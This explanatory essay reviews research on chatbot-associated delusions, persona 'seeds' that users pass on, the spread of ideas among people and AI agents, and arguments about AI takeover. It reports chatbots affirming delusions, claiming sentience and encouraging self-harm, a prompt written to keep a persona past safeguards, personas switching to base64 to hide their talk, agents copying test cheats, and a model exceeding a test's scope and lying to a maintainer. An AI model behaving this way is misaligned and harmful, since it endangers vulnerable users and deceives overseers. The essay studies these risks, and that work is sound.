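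Participants with unpredictable lives and little support tended to report the largest gains. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 conversations, and distortion was more common when users were vulnerable. The two findings are compatible, because someone with few other people to turn to may benefit more from a chatbot and also be harmed more by it.

The ethnography can't establish how often people benefit from chatbots. Beacock and colleagues recruited people who already used chatbots every day, so anyone who had given up after a bad experience was unlikely to take part, and they had no comparison group of people who didn't use them. Some participants reported no gain in agency. Others worried about losing abilities. One of them, Travis, caught himself about to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum. The researchers accept that some of the gains may be illusory,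 or may leave people less capable later.

### Signs of psychosis among ChatGPT users

Neither study estimated how many users are seriously ill. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users show possible signs of an emergency involving psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high energy and mood). About 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

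Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) calculate in *An Echo Chamber of One* that 0.07% of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time is 560,000 people.

The 0.07% includes both people who were already psychotic before they opened ChatGPT and people who became psychotic while using it, so it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made ill. To tell whether 0.07% is high, readers would need to know what share of similar people show such signs in a week without using chatbots, and OpenAI did not give that base rate.

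The figure may also include many healthy people. Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 users show these signs, and that a detector finds all of them but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 15 people, and about 10 of them will be false alarms. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate some false positives to find most real cases. It also says that its estimates may change considerably and that later figures may not be comparable, so a future rise or fall may be hard to interpret.

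### How one spiral developed

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines chat logs from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Unlike percentages, these logs can show how someone comes to believe something strange.

One of these users repeatedly engaged in sexual role play with a chatbot. The user asked it for a ritual message that would preserve the character's personality despite the chatbot's safeguards. The chatbot wrote one that described the character as "mythic, poetic, sensuous, holy, and untamed". The user pasted this message into one conversation after another and kept revising it. The chatbot then claimed that the message had caused "emergent behavior" and told the user, "You built a symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

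The message would have worked even if there was nothing conscious to preserve. A language model continues the text it receives, so a conversation that opens with a description of a character is likely to produce that character. But to the user, this must have looked like a successful experiment, because the character had come back and the chatbot had explained why. Some people share such messages, which lets a persona pass from one user to another.

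In another spiral, a user had long conversations about the drug DMT and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics, then tried to found a church and wrote at length as a prophet. Another user came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that its employees therefore had to die. This user died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

### What the logs have in common

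The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages, too many to label by hand, so Moore and colleagues had a language model check each message for 28 features, such as a user stating a delusion or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. The model's labels matched the majority human label on 78% of the judgements in a test sample, so the results are approximate.

The chatbots showed some form of sycophancy in more than 70% of their messages. They attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. All 19 users treated the chatbot as sentient at some point, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was sentient.

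Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message that expressed romantic interest as after other messages at a similar point. This may be because affection from a chatbot keeps people talking, or because people who are already attached both talk longer and express more affection. The logs aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

The chatbots often handled crises badly. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases. In about 10%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbots encouraged the violent thoughts, with 17% in one place and a third in others.

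Moore and colleagues had no comparison group of people who used chatbots heavily without coming to harm. They also left out logs with no sign of delusions, so the sample can't show how common delusions are. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, which may have flattered other users just as much without the same consequences.

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers more cases in less detail. It analyses 185 reports sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by AI, which also supplied some of the logs. Users wrote 95 of the reports, and relatives, partners and others wrote the rest.

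Clinicians found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). In 50 of these, the writer indicated that the chatbot had validated the beliefs. The real number may be higher, because the writers of the other 52 may not have mentioned it. Of all 185 reports, 57% described social isolation, 33% a relationship breakdown and 17% a job loss. Four described a death by suicide.

Many of the users who reported on themselves were not in good mental health to begin with: 55% mentioned some psychiatric diagnosis, and 8% mentioned a psychotic disorder. Across all reports, only 5.9% mentioned an earlier psychotic disorder, but the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses, so this figure doesn't show how many users had been well before.

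In most of the 86 reports that dated the harm, it began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, and that month it also let ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations. Morrin and colleagues point out that the cluster may just reflect the growing use of chatbots. The survey also opened in August 2025, when harm from the previous few months would have been easiest to remember. The reports are unverified and come from people who wanted to report harm, so they are a reason to investigate but can't show how common such harm is.

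### Newer models in the same conversations

The chatbots in these logs are now old. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested how newer ones would have answered 18 similar users from the same collection of logs. It used 589 different conversation histories of up to 20 messages, each chosen to test for one or more behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. This made 677 test cases in all.

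The researchers gave a model the original conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply, which another model scored. For the user's next message, they went back to the original transcript, so a model's replies never influenced the rest of the conversation.

| Source of the replies | Endorsed a delusion | Claimed or implied sentience | Discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
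| Original chats | 85% | 81% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 37% | 45% | 30% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% | 14% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12% | 27% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32% | 50% | 37% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62% | 66% | 37% |

Comparing the newer models with the original chats exaggerates how much chatbots have improved. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies, but when the researchers tested it again, it endorsed delusions less than half as often. They had deliberately chosen histories in which the original chatbot behaved badly, and this selection alone can produce a drop. For example, if a chatbot endorses a delusion half the time, at random, and researchers keep only the conversations in which it did so, the original rate will be 100%, but the rate in a second test will be about 50%. The original chatbots may also have had hidden instructions or memories of earlier conversations that the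 test lacked.

The retested GPT-4o is therefore a fairer baseline. GPT-5.4 did far better than this baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro was only slightly better at avoiding delusions, and Grok 4.20 was much worse. So affirming delusions is avoidable, but newer models do not automatically avoid it. Larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones. The study did not cover the newer models that companies have since released.

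Models also look safer when tested with short conversation histories, and real spirals can run to thousands of messages. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%.

The test measures how a chatbot responds partway through a conversation that began with another chatbot. A user who had talked to GPT-5.4 from the start might never have reached that point. It is also hard to judge what counts as reinforcing a delusion. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of ChatGPT, quotes an observer who at first thought GPT-5's elaborate language was reinforcing a delusion, but found on a closer reading that GPT-5 had only been repeating the same content.

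### Cause, trigger or subject matter

A chatbot can affirm a delusion without having caused it. Suppose the man from the earlier example, whose chatbot agreed that his neighbours were spying on him, developed psychosis. The chatbot might have made him ill when he would otherwise have stayed well. It might have triggered an illness he was already prone to, or sustained a suspicion that would otherwise have faded. Or it might have influenced only what his delusions were about, so that without it he would have been equally ill but afraid of something else.

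Delusions have long involved technology. Moore and colleagues mention a famous 1919 paper about patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, in some cases through invisible wires. That machine didn't exist, so it can't have made anyone ill, but chatbots are real and reply to their users. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that this is new because a chatbot can help build the delusion. They compare this to *folie à deux*, in which two people share a delusion.

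They use this comparison to weigh whether "AI psychosis" should become a separate diagnosis. One argument in favour is that the reported cases look unusual. Most involve delusions, while hallucinations are rare and confused speech is not prominent. Many of the people withdraw from others but remain intensely sociable with the chatbot. However, this description comes largely from press reports and individual case studies, and a coherent delusion documented in a chat log makes a better news story than confused speech. Another argument in favour is that a recognised name could prompt doctors to ask about chatbots and help regulators count cases.

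One argument against a new diagnosis is that the name implies a cause nobody has established. Doctors can already record that chatbot use triggered or prolonged a recognised type of illness. A new diagnosis based on a few anecdotes might also stigmatise patients or draw attention away from other harms, such as chatbots encouraging suicide. Au Yeung and colleagues do not settle the question, but they prefer the term "AI-associated psychosis" because it does not assume a cause.

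Individual cases usually have several possible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) lists documented examples. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis came to believe that she could digitally resurrect a dead sibling through a chatbot. She had depression, anxiety and ADHD, had gone 36 hours without enough sleep, and had recently resumed taking a stimulant. A 41-year-old man developed delusions after long use of AI at work, but he had also been sleeping little and taking hormone supplements, and had previously had a drug-induced psychosis.

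A third case involved a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum with no earlier psychiatric incidents. He developed grandiose delusions and went to hospital several times. In one 48-hour period, his conversations ran to more than 1,400 messages, an average of one every two minutes. The conversations may have made him ill by keeping him awake, or he may already have been ill and unable to sleep or stop typing. If the first explanation is right, a chatbot could contribute to psychosis just by always being available, whatever it said.

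The evidence best supports the idea that chatbots prolong and elaborate delusions that have already begun. In the logs, chatbots elaborate on users' delusions, and *The Dynamics of Delusion* found that they influenced what users went on to say. Chatbots may well trigger illness in people prone to it, especially in combination with lost sleep, but the case reports can't separate these factors. There is no good evidence yet that a chatbot alone can make a healthy person psychotic.

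Hospital records could help show whether chatbots cause or trigger psychosis, because they do not depend on people volunteering for a study of AI. If chatbots do, the total number of new cases should rise as more people use them, particularly among heavy users, whereas it should not rise if they affect only the subject matter of delusions. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatric case notes by Olsen and co-authors, which found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But chatbots appear in such notes only when someone thought to bring them up. Au Yeung and colleagues therefore want psychiatrists to take a "technological history" routinely during assessments. This could also help patients immediately, since a doctor who learns that a chatbot is reinforcing a delusion can try to stop that without knowing how the delusion began.

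## Ideas and habits that spread from person to person and machine to machine

A delusion that one person develops with a chatbot and never passes on harms that person and perhaps the people close to them. But if each believer convinces several others, the delusion can reach people who have never used a chatbot. The spread of a harm can therefore matter more than how often it starts.

### Selection for being copied

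In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), the biologist Richard Dawkins argued that culture evolves by something like natural selection. He coined the word "meme" for an idea, phrase or practice that people copy from one another, such as a tune or a catchphrase. The copies vary, and people notice and copy some variants more than others. Those variants become more common, whatever people's reasons for copying them.

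People often repeat an idea because it is true or useful, but also because it is frightening, flattering or easy to remember. Suppose two versions of a chain letter are going round, and only one threatens bad luck to anyone who fails to pass it on. The threatening version will probably become more common, even though it makes its readers anxious and its author may have meant it as a joke. Harmful ideas can therefore spread without anyone intending harm.

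### Copying and reconstruction

The anthropologist Dan Sperber objected that people rarely copy ideas. Natural selection needs accurate copying, because otherwise a variant's advantage disappears before it can build up. Someone who retells a story usually remembers the gist and rebuilds the rest from what they already know.

In an essay published in 2000, Sperber asked readers to imagine a line of people, each of whom copies the previous person's drawing. If the first drawing is a scribble, the tenth will probably look different. If it is a slightly crooked five-pointed star, the tenth will still be a star, because each person recognises the shape and draws it from the idea of a star they already have, rather than because they copy accurately.

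Dawkins replied to examples like this that people who draw the star are copying an instruction, "draw a star", which can pass down the line without error even if every drawing is a little wrong. Sperber answered that nobody in the line hears the instruction, so each person has to work it out from prior knowledge. Joseph Henrich and Robert Boyd gave a different reply in 2002, showing mathematically that if retelling pulls stories towards a few stock versions, one of those versions can still outcompete the others, even when no single retelling is accurate. Selection can therefore still operate, but human psychology determines which versions are available.

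Experiments with AI agents support both sides. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) had one agent try to pass an idea to another, erased the conversation, and then had the second agent try to pass it to a third, for up to ten steps. The agents could remember the idea only by writing it in their own files. When they retold it in their own words, it often became a different idea. One message began as praise for America's technological dominance and ended as a remark about depending on the Linux operating system. It kept spreading even after it lost its political content. The messages that survived intact usually included an instruction to copy the text word for word. Sperber's objection is therefore much weaker for prompts, files and posts, which anyone can copy exactly, than for conversation.

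Critics also complain that memetics, the study of memes, predicts little. If researchers say that an idea spread because it was good at spreading, and their only evidence is that it spread, they have explained nothing. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called memetics a "meaningless metaphor", and the field's main journal closed in 2005. Its defenders can answer this only by stating in advance which features will help an idea spread, then checking whether they do. Most researchers who study cultural evolution now do this without assuming that ideas behave like genes.

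### The number of new adopters per adopter

The spread of an idea can be calculated the same way whether or not memes resemble genes. In an invented example, everyone who adopts a rumour tells 20 new people, and 6% of them adopt it. Each adopter then produces an average of 20 × 0.06 = 1.2 new adopters. If only 4% adopt it, the average is 0.8. The table shows the number of new adopters in later rounds if 100 people start the rumour.

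| Listeners who adopt the rumour | New adopters per adopter | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.8 | 80 | 11 | 1 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6% | 1.2 | 120 | 619 | 3,834 |

A rumour dies out if each adopter produces fewer than one new adopter on average. At an average of 0.8, a rumour that starts with 100 people reaches 100/(1 − 0.8) = 500 people, including the first 100. Above one, the rumour grows until it starts to run out of new people. At an average of 1.2, it stops growing once a sixth of the people who hear it have already adopted it. If a single person starts it, there is about a two in three chance that it dies out early.

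An experiment that compared 4% with 6% would find a difference of two people in a hundred, which seems negligible. A small average effect on individuals is therefore weak evidence that an idea will not spread. Whether the rumour is true affects its spread only if it changes how many people believe it or pass it on.

Papadopoulos and colleagues express the same threshold as a number of encounters. If an agent passes an idea on in a share p of its encounters, the idea tends to spread when agents have more than 1/p encounters each. They tested messages that told agents to carry out some action. Agents that had stored the message in their standing instructions passed it on 55% of the time, so it needed about two encounters per agent to spread. Agents that had stored it in an ordinary file passed it on 17% of the time, so it needed about six.

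Some behaviours spread only when people see several others adopt them. A person may repeat a joke after hearing it once, but join a risky protest only when a few friends are going. The sociologist Damon Centola tested this in an experiment published in 2010. He placed 1,528 people in artificial online networks and measured how many signed up for a health forum after hearing that their contacts had. In networks where a person's contacts were also linked to one another, 54% of people signed up, compared with 38% in networks with random links. The close-knit networks gave people more chances to hear about the forum from a second or third contact.

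### Personas that users passed on

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes many people who acted much like the chatbot user who kept pasting in a ritual message to bring back the same character, and who then shared their text with others. Adele Lopez set out to study chatbot users with psychosis and looked through hundreds or perhaps thousands of accounts by hand, mostly on Reddit. In the discussion that followed, she said she had recorded 115 cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between 2,000 and a few tens of thousands.

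In a typical case, a user announced that ChatGPT had "awakened" as a persona with its own name. The user began to post on the persona's behalf, and soon the chatbot was writing nearly everything on the account. Many of these users shared "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. They also made "spores", longer records that could restore one particular persona, sometimes on another company's model. The personas wrote about very similar subjects, especially spirals, recursion and their own awareness. Lopez tried a few seeds on GPT-5, and about half worked.

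A seed can work on several models for an ordinary reason. Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that language models learn to simulate many different characters during pre-training, and models trained on similar text can probably simulate similar ones.

Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a surge at the start of April. Nearly all the cases began with GPT-4o, and she suspects an update on 27 March was responsible. They became less common in August, when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o for a few days.

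This timing does not show that the personas were contagious. When many people in a town fall ill in the same week, they may have infected one another or drunk from the same well. A surge soon after an update to one product suggests a common source more than contagion. So does Lopez's observation that some users were upset to find other people posting what they had thought were their own private insights, and accused them of theft.

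*Mind Viruses* adds to the evidence for a common source. Papadopoulos and colleagues used a language model to write and revise messages, keeping those that spread best among agents. The successful messages often had themes like those Lopez found, such as consciousness, persistence and resonance. But most of these themes were about as common in messages that a model had written from scratch, before any selection. Models seem to associate them with spreading ideas. The themes helped somewhat, since messages usually spread less well without them. So GPT-4o probably produced most of the personas directly, with seeds adding some more. Nobody has measured how many new personas each persona led to, so we don't know whether they could have kept spreading without GPT-4o.

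### Emergent and agentic parasites

Lopez calls a persona parasitic when it harms its user and gets the user to spread more personas. An emergent parasite is a pattern of text that happens to make people repeat it, much as a tapeworm spreads without a plan. An agentic parasite would be a persona that deliberately used people to spread itself. Lopez thinks most cases are probably emergent, although many look deliberate to her.

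In one case that looks deliberate, two personas switched their conversation to base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters and numbers. Their users probably could no longer follow it. But a model playing a secretive character will write secretive things whether or not it has a plan. The adaptation test would be more informative. If reposting stopped producing new personas, an agentic parasite would try another method, while an emergent one would continue as before until people lost interest.

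Lopez's evidence that most of the personas were harmful is weak. She judged harm mainly from signs that the personas reinforced their users' false beliefs, and she left out most of the details to protect the users' privacy. She also found only people who posted in public, so her sample would not include someone who enjoyed talking to a persona for a month and then stopped without posting about it.

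### Testing the comparison with parasites

Douglas (2026), in *Persona Parasitology*, tries to draw predictions from the comparison. Douglas argues that the parasite is the pattern of information that gets copied, and that the persona is more like a symptom. A persona could therefore be kind, and even sincere, while the pattern that produced it harmed people. In biology, a parasite that needs its host to stay active tends to become milder, and one that can spread from a dead host has less reason to. Douglas applies this to four routes:

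| How the pattern spreads | What it needs from people | Harm to people that it can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Through a long private relationship with a persona | They must keep coming back | Little |
| Through posts on social media | They must be well enough to post | More |
| Through text that developers later use for training | They must upload the text once | A great deal |
| Through messages between AI systems | Nothing | No limit |

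Douglas predicted that distinct strains would appear within about a year, each suited to one route. If the personas still looked uniform in late 2026, or if the same ones used several routes, this would count against the comparison. Lopez's cases already counted against it to some extent, because many of the same users had long relationships with their personas, posted on social media and wrote manifestos that they hoped would enter training data. A commenter on Douglas's essay said that new cases seemed to have stopped appearing in large numbers once GPT-4o was gone. If so, there may have been too few generations for strains to form. Douglas allows for this but accepts that the comparison would then be of little use for prediction.

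A more basic objection is that the users may have acted out of misguided altruism. A commenter on Lopez's essay points out that someone who believes a persona is sentient and in danger of deletion has good reason to post on its behalf. Calling such people infected would be like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud, without mentioning that Christians believe it is true. Lopez replied that a host's good intentions do not make a parasite harmless. She also thinks many users acted from an inflated sense of importance that the persona had encouraged.

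The two explanations are compatible. Altruism can explain why a person helps a persona, while selection can explain which personas get the most help. If people work harder for a persona that says it fears deletion, such personas will become more common, whether or not any of them feels fear. As in Sperber's argument, though, the explanation depends on people's beliefs and sympathies, so predicting which persona will spread next requires studying those too. Beliefs also matter when choosing a remedy, because someone who acts on a mistaken belief may act differently after learning how a persona works.

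### Cheating among AI agents

Experiments can measure contagion much better than a search of Reddit, because researchers can decide who sees what. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up cheating from one another. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests used to check the program had a wrong answer. For example, the test for an addition program might give 6 as the answer to 2 + 3. An honest agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, or report that the test was faulty. A cheating agent would break the instructions by writing a program that gave 6 for that sum alone.

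The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, each a separate session of a model. Of these agents, 16,129 used the same model, gpt-5.6-luna, so the sample is less varied than its size suggests. Agents in teams could open a record of the programs their teammates had submitted. The table gives results from several of the gpt-5.6-luna experiments.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
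| Only honest work in the team's record | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record, nearly always marked as rejected by an AI reviewer | 34% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an accepted cheat | 70% |
| New problem in the same conversation, after seeing an empty record | 32% |

Agents also cheated without a bad example to copy. In one experiment, 33% of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team's instructions that told agents their programs would be accepted if they passed the tests. When agents working alone got the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated.

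Agents may have copied an accepted cheat because they took its acceptance as permission. When the record included a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. But permission can't be the whole explanation, because about a third of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that a reviewer had rejected. The cheat also showed them how to pass a test that every honest program failed. Persuasion seems to have added nothing, since the other agents cheated no more often when the cheating agent recommended its method in the team's chat than when it stayed silent.

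One exposure was usually enough. A single accepted cheat in the record raised the rate from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, and three raised it only to 94%. This differs from Centola's health forum, where people responded to hearing from several contacts.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest programs of six neighbours, without labels. Each network contained one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. In the networks where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating among the remaining 191 rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one.

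Most of the agents that cheated in the first round can't have copied the planted cheater, because it had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191. They may have cheated because they saw honest teammates fail. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated when they could see that six honest teammates had all failed. After the first round, the number of cheaters grew by a factor of about 1.4 per round, but this includes agents that cheated repeatedly or started on their own, so it doesn't measure how many others each cheater led to cheat.

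The cheating habit did not last long either. When all the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, none cheated. In the smaller experiments, an agent that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again in the same conversation, but a new agent that received only its notes cheated little more than usual (39% compared with 32%). The models' weights never changed, so an agent that starts afresh is free of the habit unless it finds another cheat to copy.

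Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test whenever it saw an accepted cheat. In a different set of tests, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more readily than GPT-5.5. They also passed programs down a chain of agents. Over the full set of tasks, cheating generally faded because honest solutions diluted it. On hard tasks, which produced few honest solutions, it could persist or even grow after the original cheat had left the chain. Whether the same habit is above the threshold can therefore depend on the kind of work.

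There is some evidence outside experiments that habits spread between AI agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes agents that seem to have picked up bad behaviour from one another through a message board, but notes that the agents that found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

Cheating that spreads between machines becomes a cognitive hazard when people trust the test results and conclude that a faulty program works. Until then, it changes nobody's mind. It is also not a sign of a takeover, because an agent can copy a cheat without trying to spread it.

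### Ideas among AI agents

Adopting an ideology doesn't help an agent get its program past the tests, as copying a cheat does, and Papadopoulos and colleagues found that ideologies were harder to spread. The researchers had to refine their messages over many generations, and harmful ones, such as a call for AI to dominate humans, spread less well than a love of whales. A short warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune, and some of the warned agents talked agents that had adopted the idea out of it. When agents communicated through a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, messages alone failed to spread. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread ideas but no great success.

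Agents can also influence each other in less obvious ways than by passing on a message that contains instructions to copy it. *Thought Virus* reports that a bias planted in one agent, using words unrelated to the subject of the bias, weakened but persisted as it passed through a network of six agents. *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) found that agents became more antisocial as they played games with one another, and that repeating their original instructions often made this worse. A warning may work well against an idea that agents can recognise but do little to stop a gradual change in their behaviour.

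### Chatbot words in human speech

People pick up habits from machines too. ChatGPT uses some words, such as "delve" and "meticulous", much more often than people used to. These words became more common in scientific papers after its release in late 2022, but that may be only because scientists let chatbots edit their drafts. Speech is better evidence. In 2024 Yakura and co-authors transcribed about 280,000 academic talks from YouTube and found that speakers had begun to use these words more often than earlier trends would predict.

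Some of those speakers may have been reading from scripts that a chatbot helped write. Anderson and co-authors reduced this problem in 2025 by studying 22 million words of unscripted conversation from podcasts about science and technology. Words associated with chatbots had become moderately more common since 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. Neither study shows whether a speaker learned a word from a chatbot or from a colleague. Some of the words might also have become more common without chatbots, which learn from what people write.

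If chatbots did cause the change, they did so without anyone intending it. But saying "delve" is harmless, and we can learn little from the result about whether beliefs spread in the same way. A word makes no claim, so people exercising what Mercier calls open vigilance have little reason to resist it.

### Ideas that no longer need people

Until recently, every idea needed people to spread it. Kulveit, in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, argues that this has protected us from the worst ones. In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would rise and drive out the British. A cattle disease was already spreading, which made the prophecy more believable. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. Kulveit says that the belief died with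 the community it destroyed, and that any idea that ruins its believers will tend to disappear the same way.

A virus that spreads mainly in one species can keep spreading however deadly it is to another. Kulveit fears that the same will be true of ideas that spread mainly among AI systems. If these ideas no longer depend on people, they could become arbitrarily harmful to us and still spread.

The historical example is weak. As a commenter on the essay points out, there are now more than nine million Xhosa, and most descend from survivors, so the belief did not disappear by killing everyone who might hold it. A simpler explanation is that people stopped believing the prophecy when the ancestors failed to return. If so, people used their own judgement to reject it, though only after terrible harm, and the important question is whether AI systems would judge such ideas any better.

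The same commenter argues that Kulveit's reasoning leads to a false conclusion. Most of the world's ideas have never needed Xhosa believers, yet world culture has not evolved to be as bad as possible for the Xhosa. Another commenter points out that ideas that can do without people would evolve without regard to human welfare, which is different from evolving to harm people. Similarly, whether a virus needs humans to spread does not determine how deadly it is to them. Rabies spreads mainly among animals and almost always kills people who develop symptoms, while West Nile virus spreads mainly among birds, and most people who catch it never feel ill.

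Kulveit is therefore right that a limit is missing, but this does not show that anything would push ideas towards harming us. That push would have to come from something else, such as competition for money or computing power that people also need. Kulveit thinks ideas are more likely to persuade people to devote resources to spreading them. Such ideas would still depend on people being well enough to provide those resources, so some of the old protection would remain.

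AI systems also influence which ideas spread. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' experiments, many models refused to pass on harmful ideas even though no human was taking part. Their developers had trained them to refuse, and this training can limit an idea's spread, as its dependence on healthy human believers once did. How well this works depends on the model. The call for AI to dominate humans spread among copies of Gemini 3 Flash but not among copies of Claude Haiku 4.5.

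## Arguments about how each risk could become a catastrophe

Ideas that spread from machine to machine would be far more dangerous if those machines had power over people. Writers on AI risk disagree about how machines might get that power and whether they would need goals of their own to get it. The worst outcome they consider is an existential catastrophe, which would kill everyone or permanently end people's ability to decide their own future.

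### The argument for takeover

The usual argument has four steps:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are capable enough to defeat human attempts to control them.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that differ from what people want.
3. Control over people, money and computers helps with almost any goal, so these systems will have reason to seek it.
4. People will fail to notice in time, or will be unable to stop them.

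The second step depends on how developers train AI. In Toronto in November 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and Paul Christiano, who helped invent training on feedback, warned that such training rewards a system for getting a high score and does not teach it to help people (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A system trained for a high score can learn the wrong goal, as the coin-collecting agent did, but many wrong goals are harmless. For example, a chatbot that sought only approval for its current answer would gain little by controlling a country.

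The third step therefore applies mainly to goals that last a long time or are hard to satisfy. An agent that has to keep a website running forever will fail if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even if nobody told it to protect itself. That reason is weaker for an agent that only has to fix a bug by noon.

However, even a limited task can bring a system into conflict with people. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Christiano describes an agent that lied to a human software maintainer who was in its way, and invented a supporter to put pressure on them.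 The testers had deliberately given the model internet access and turned off some of its safeguards. The incident shows a model choosing deception to complete the task it had been set, but it was not an attempt to gain lasting power.

Modest disagreements about the steps can lead to disagreements about the conclusion. Someone who gives each of the four steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, puts the chance of takeover by this route at 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Someone who gives each step 50% puts it at about 6%.

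### How close takeover might be

Christiano defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. He thinks there is a high risk of this within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying that the chance is "something like a coin flip" if AI development continues as rapidly as possible. In *Paul Christiano* (2026), an interview with Patel, he put the risk over the next year at closer to 10% than 1%. He also gave about a one in three chance that companies will build superintelligence, meaning AI much better than humans at almost everything, within a year if they do not slow down.

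These numbers are the judgement of one well-informed person, who recently joined OpenAI's board, not a calculation that others can check. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control. Companies report how their models do on tests of alignment, which is how far a system does what its developers intend. But training may simply have taught the models to do well on those tests.

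METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against shutdown attempts. It expected agents to get substantially better at this within months.

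In August 2026 Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody had discovered. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment had been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could veto their review, but it removed nothing and they did not change their conclusions.

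If they are right, the takeover argument currently fails at its first step, but that will become less reassuring as models improve. AI that does AI research could speed up that improvement. In a November 2026 review of Anthropic's section on automated research, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's verdicts are compatible with Christiano's warning, because METR was assessing models that existed in July and he was predicting what companies will build next.

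### Persuasion tools and stronger ideologies

In *Persuasion Tools* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo made an early argument that AI without goals of its own could lead to catastrophe. He was writing about news feeds, chatbots, software that analyses an audience, and a "coach" that reads someone's conversations and advises the user on how to win that person over.

Kokotajlo expected such tools to improve faster than people's defences, because they can learn constantly from millions of conversations, whereas earlier propagandists got slow and unreliable feedback. Ideological groups would use the tools to keep members and recruit new ones. Larger groups would have more money and data, which would give them better tools and make them larger still. He thought the world would probably end up with fewer and more powerful ideologies, and that people divided between them would be worse at solving shared problems,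 including how to control AI.

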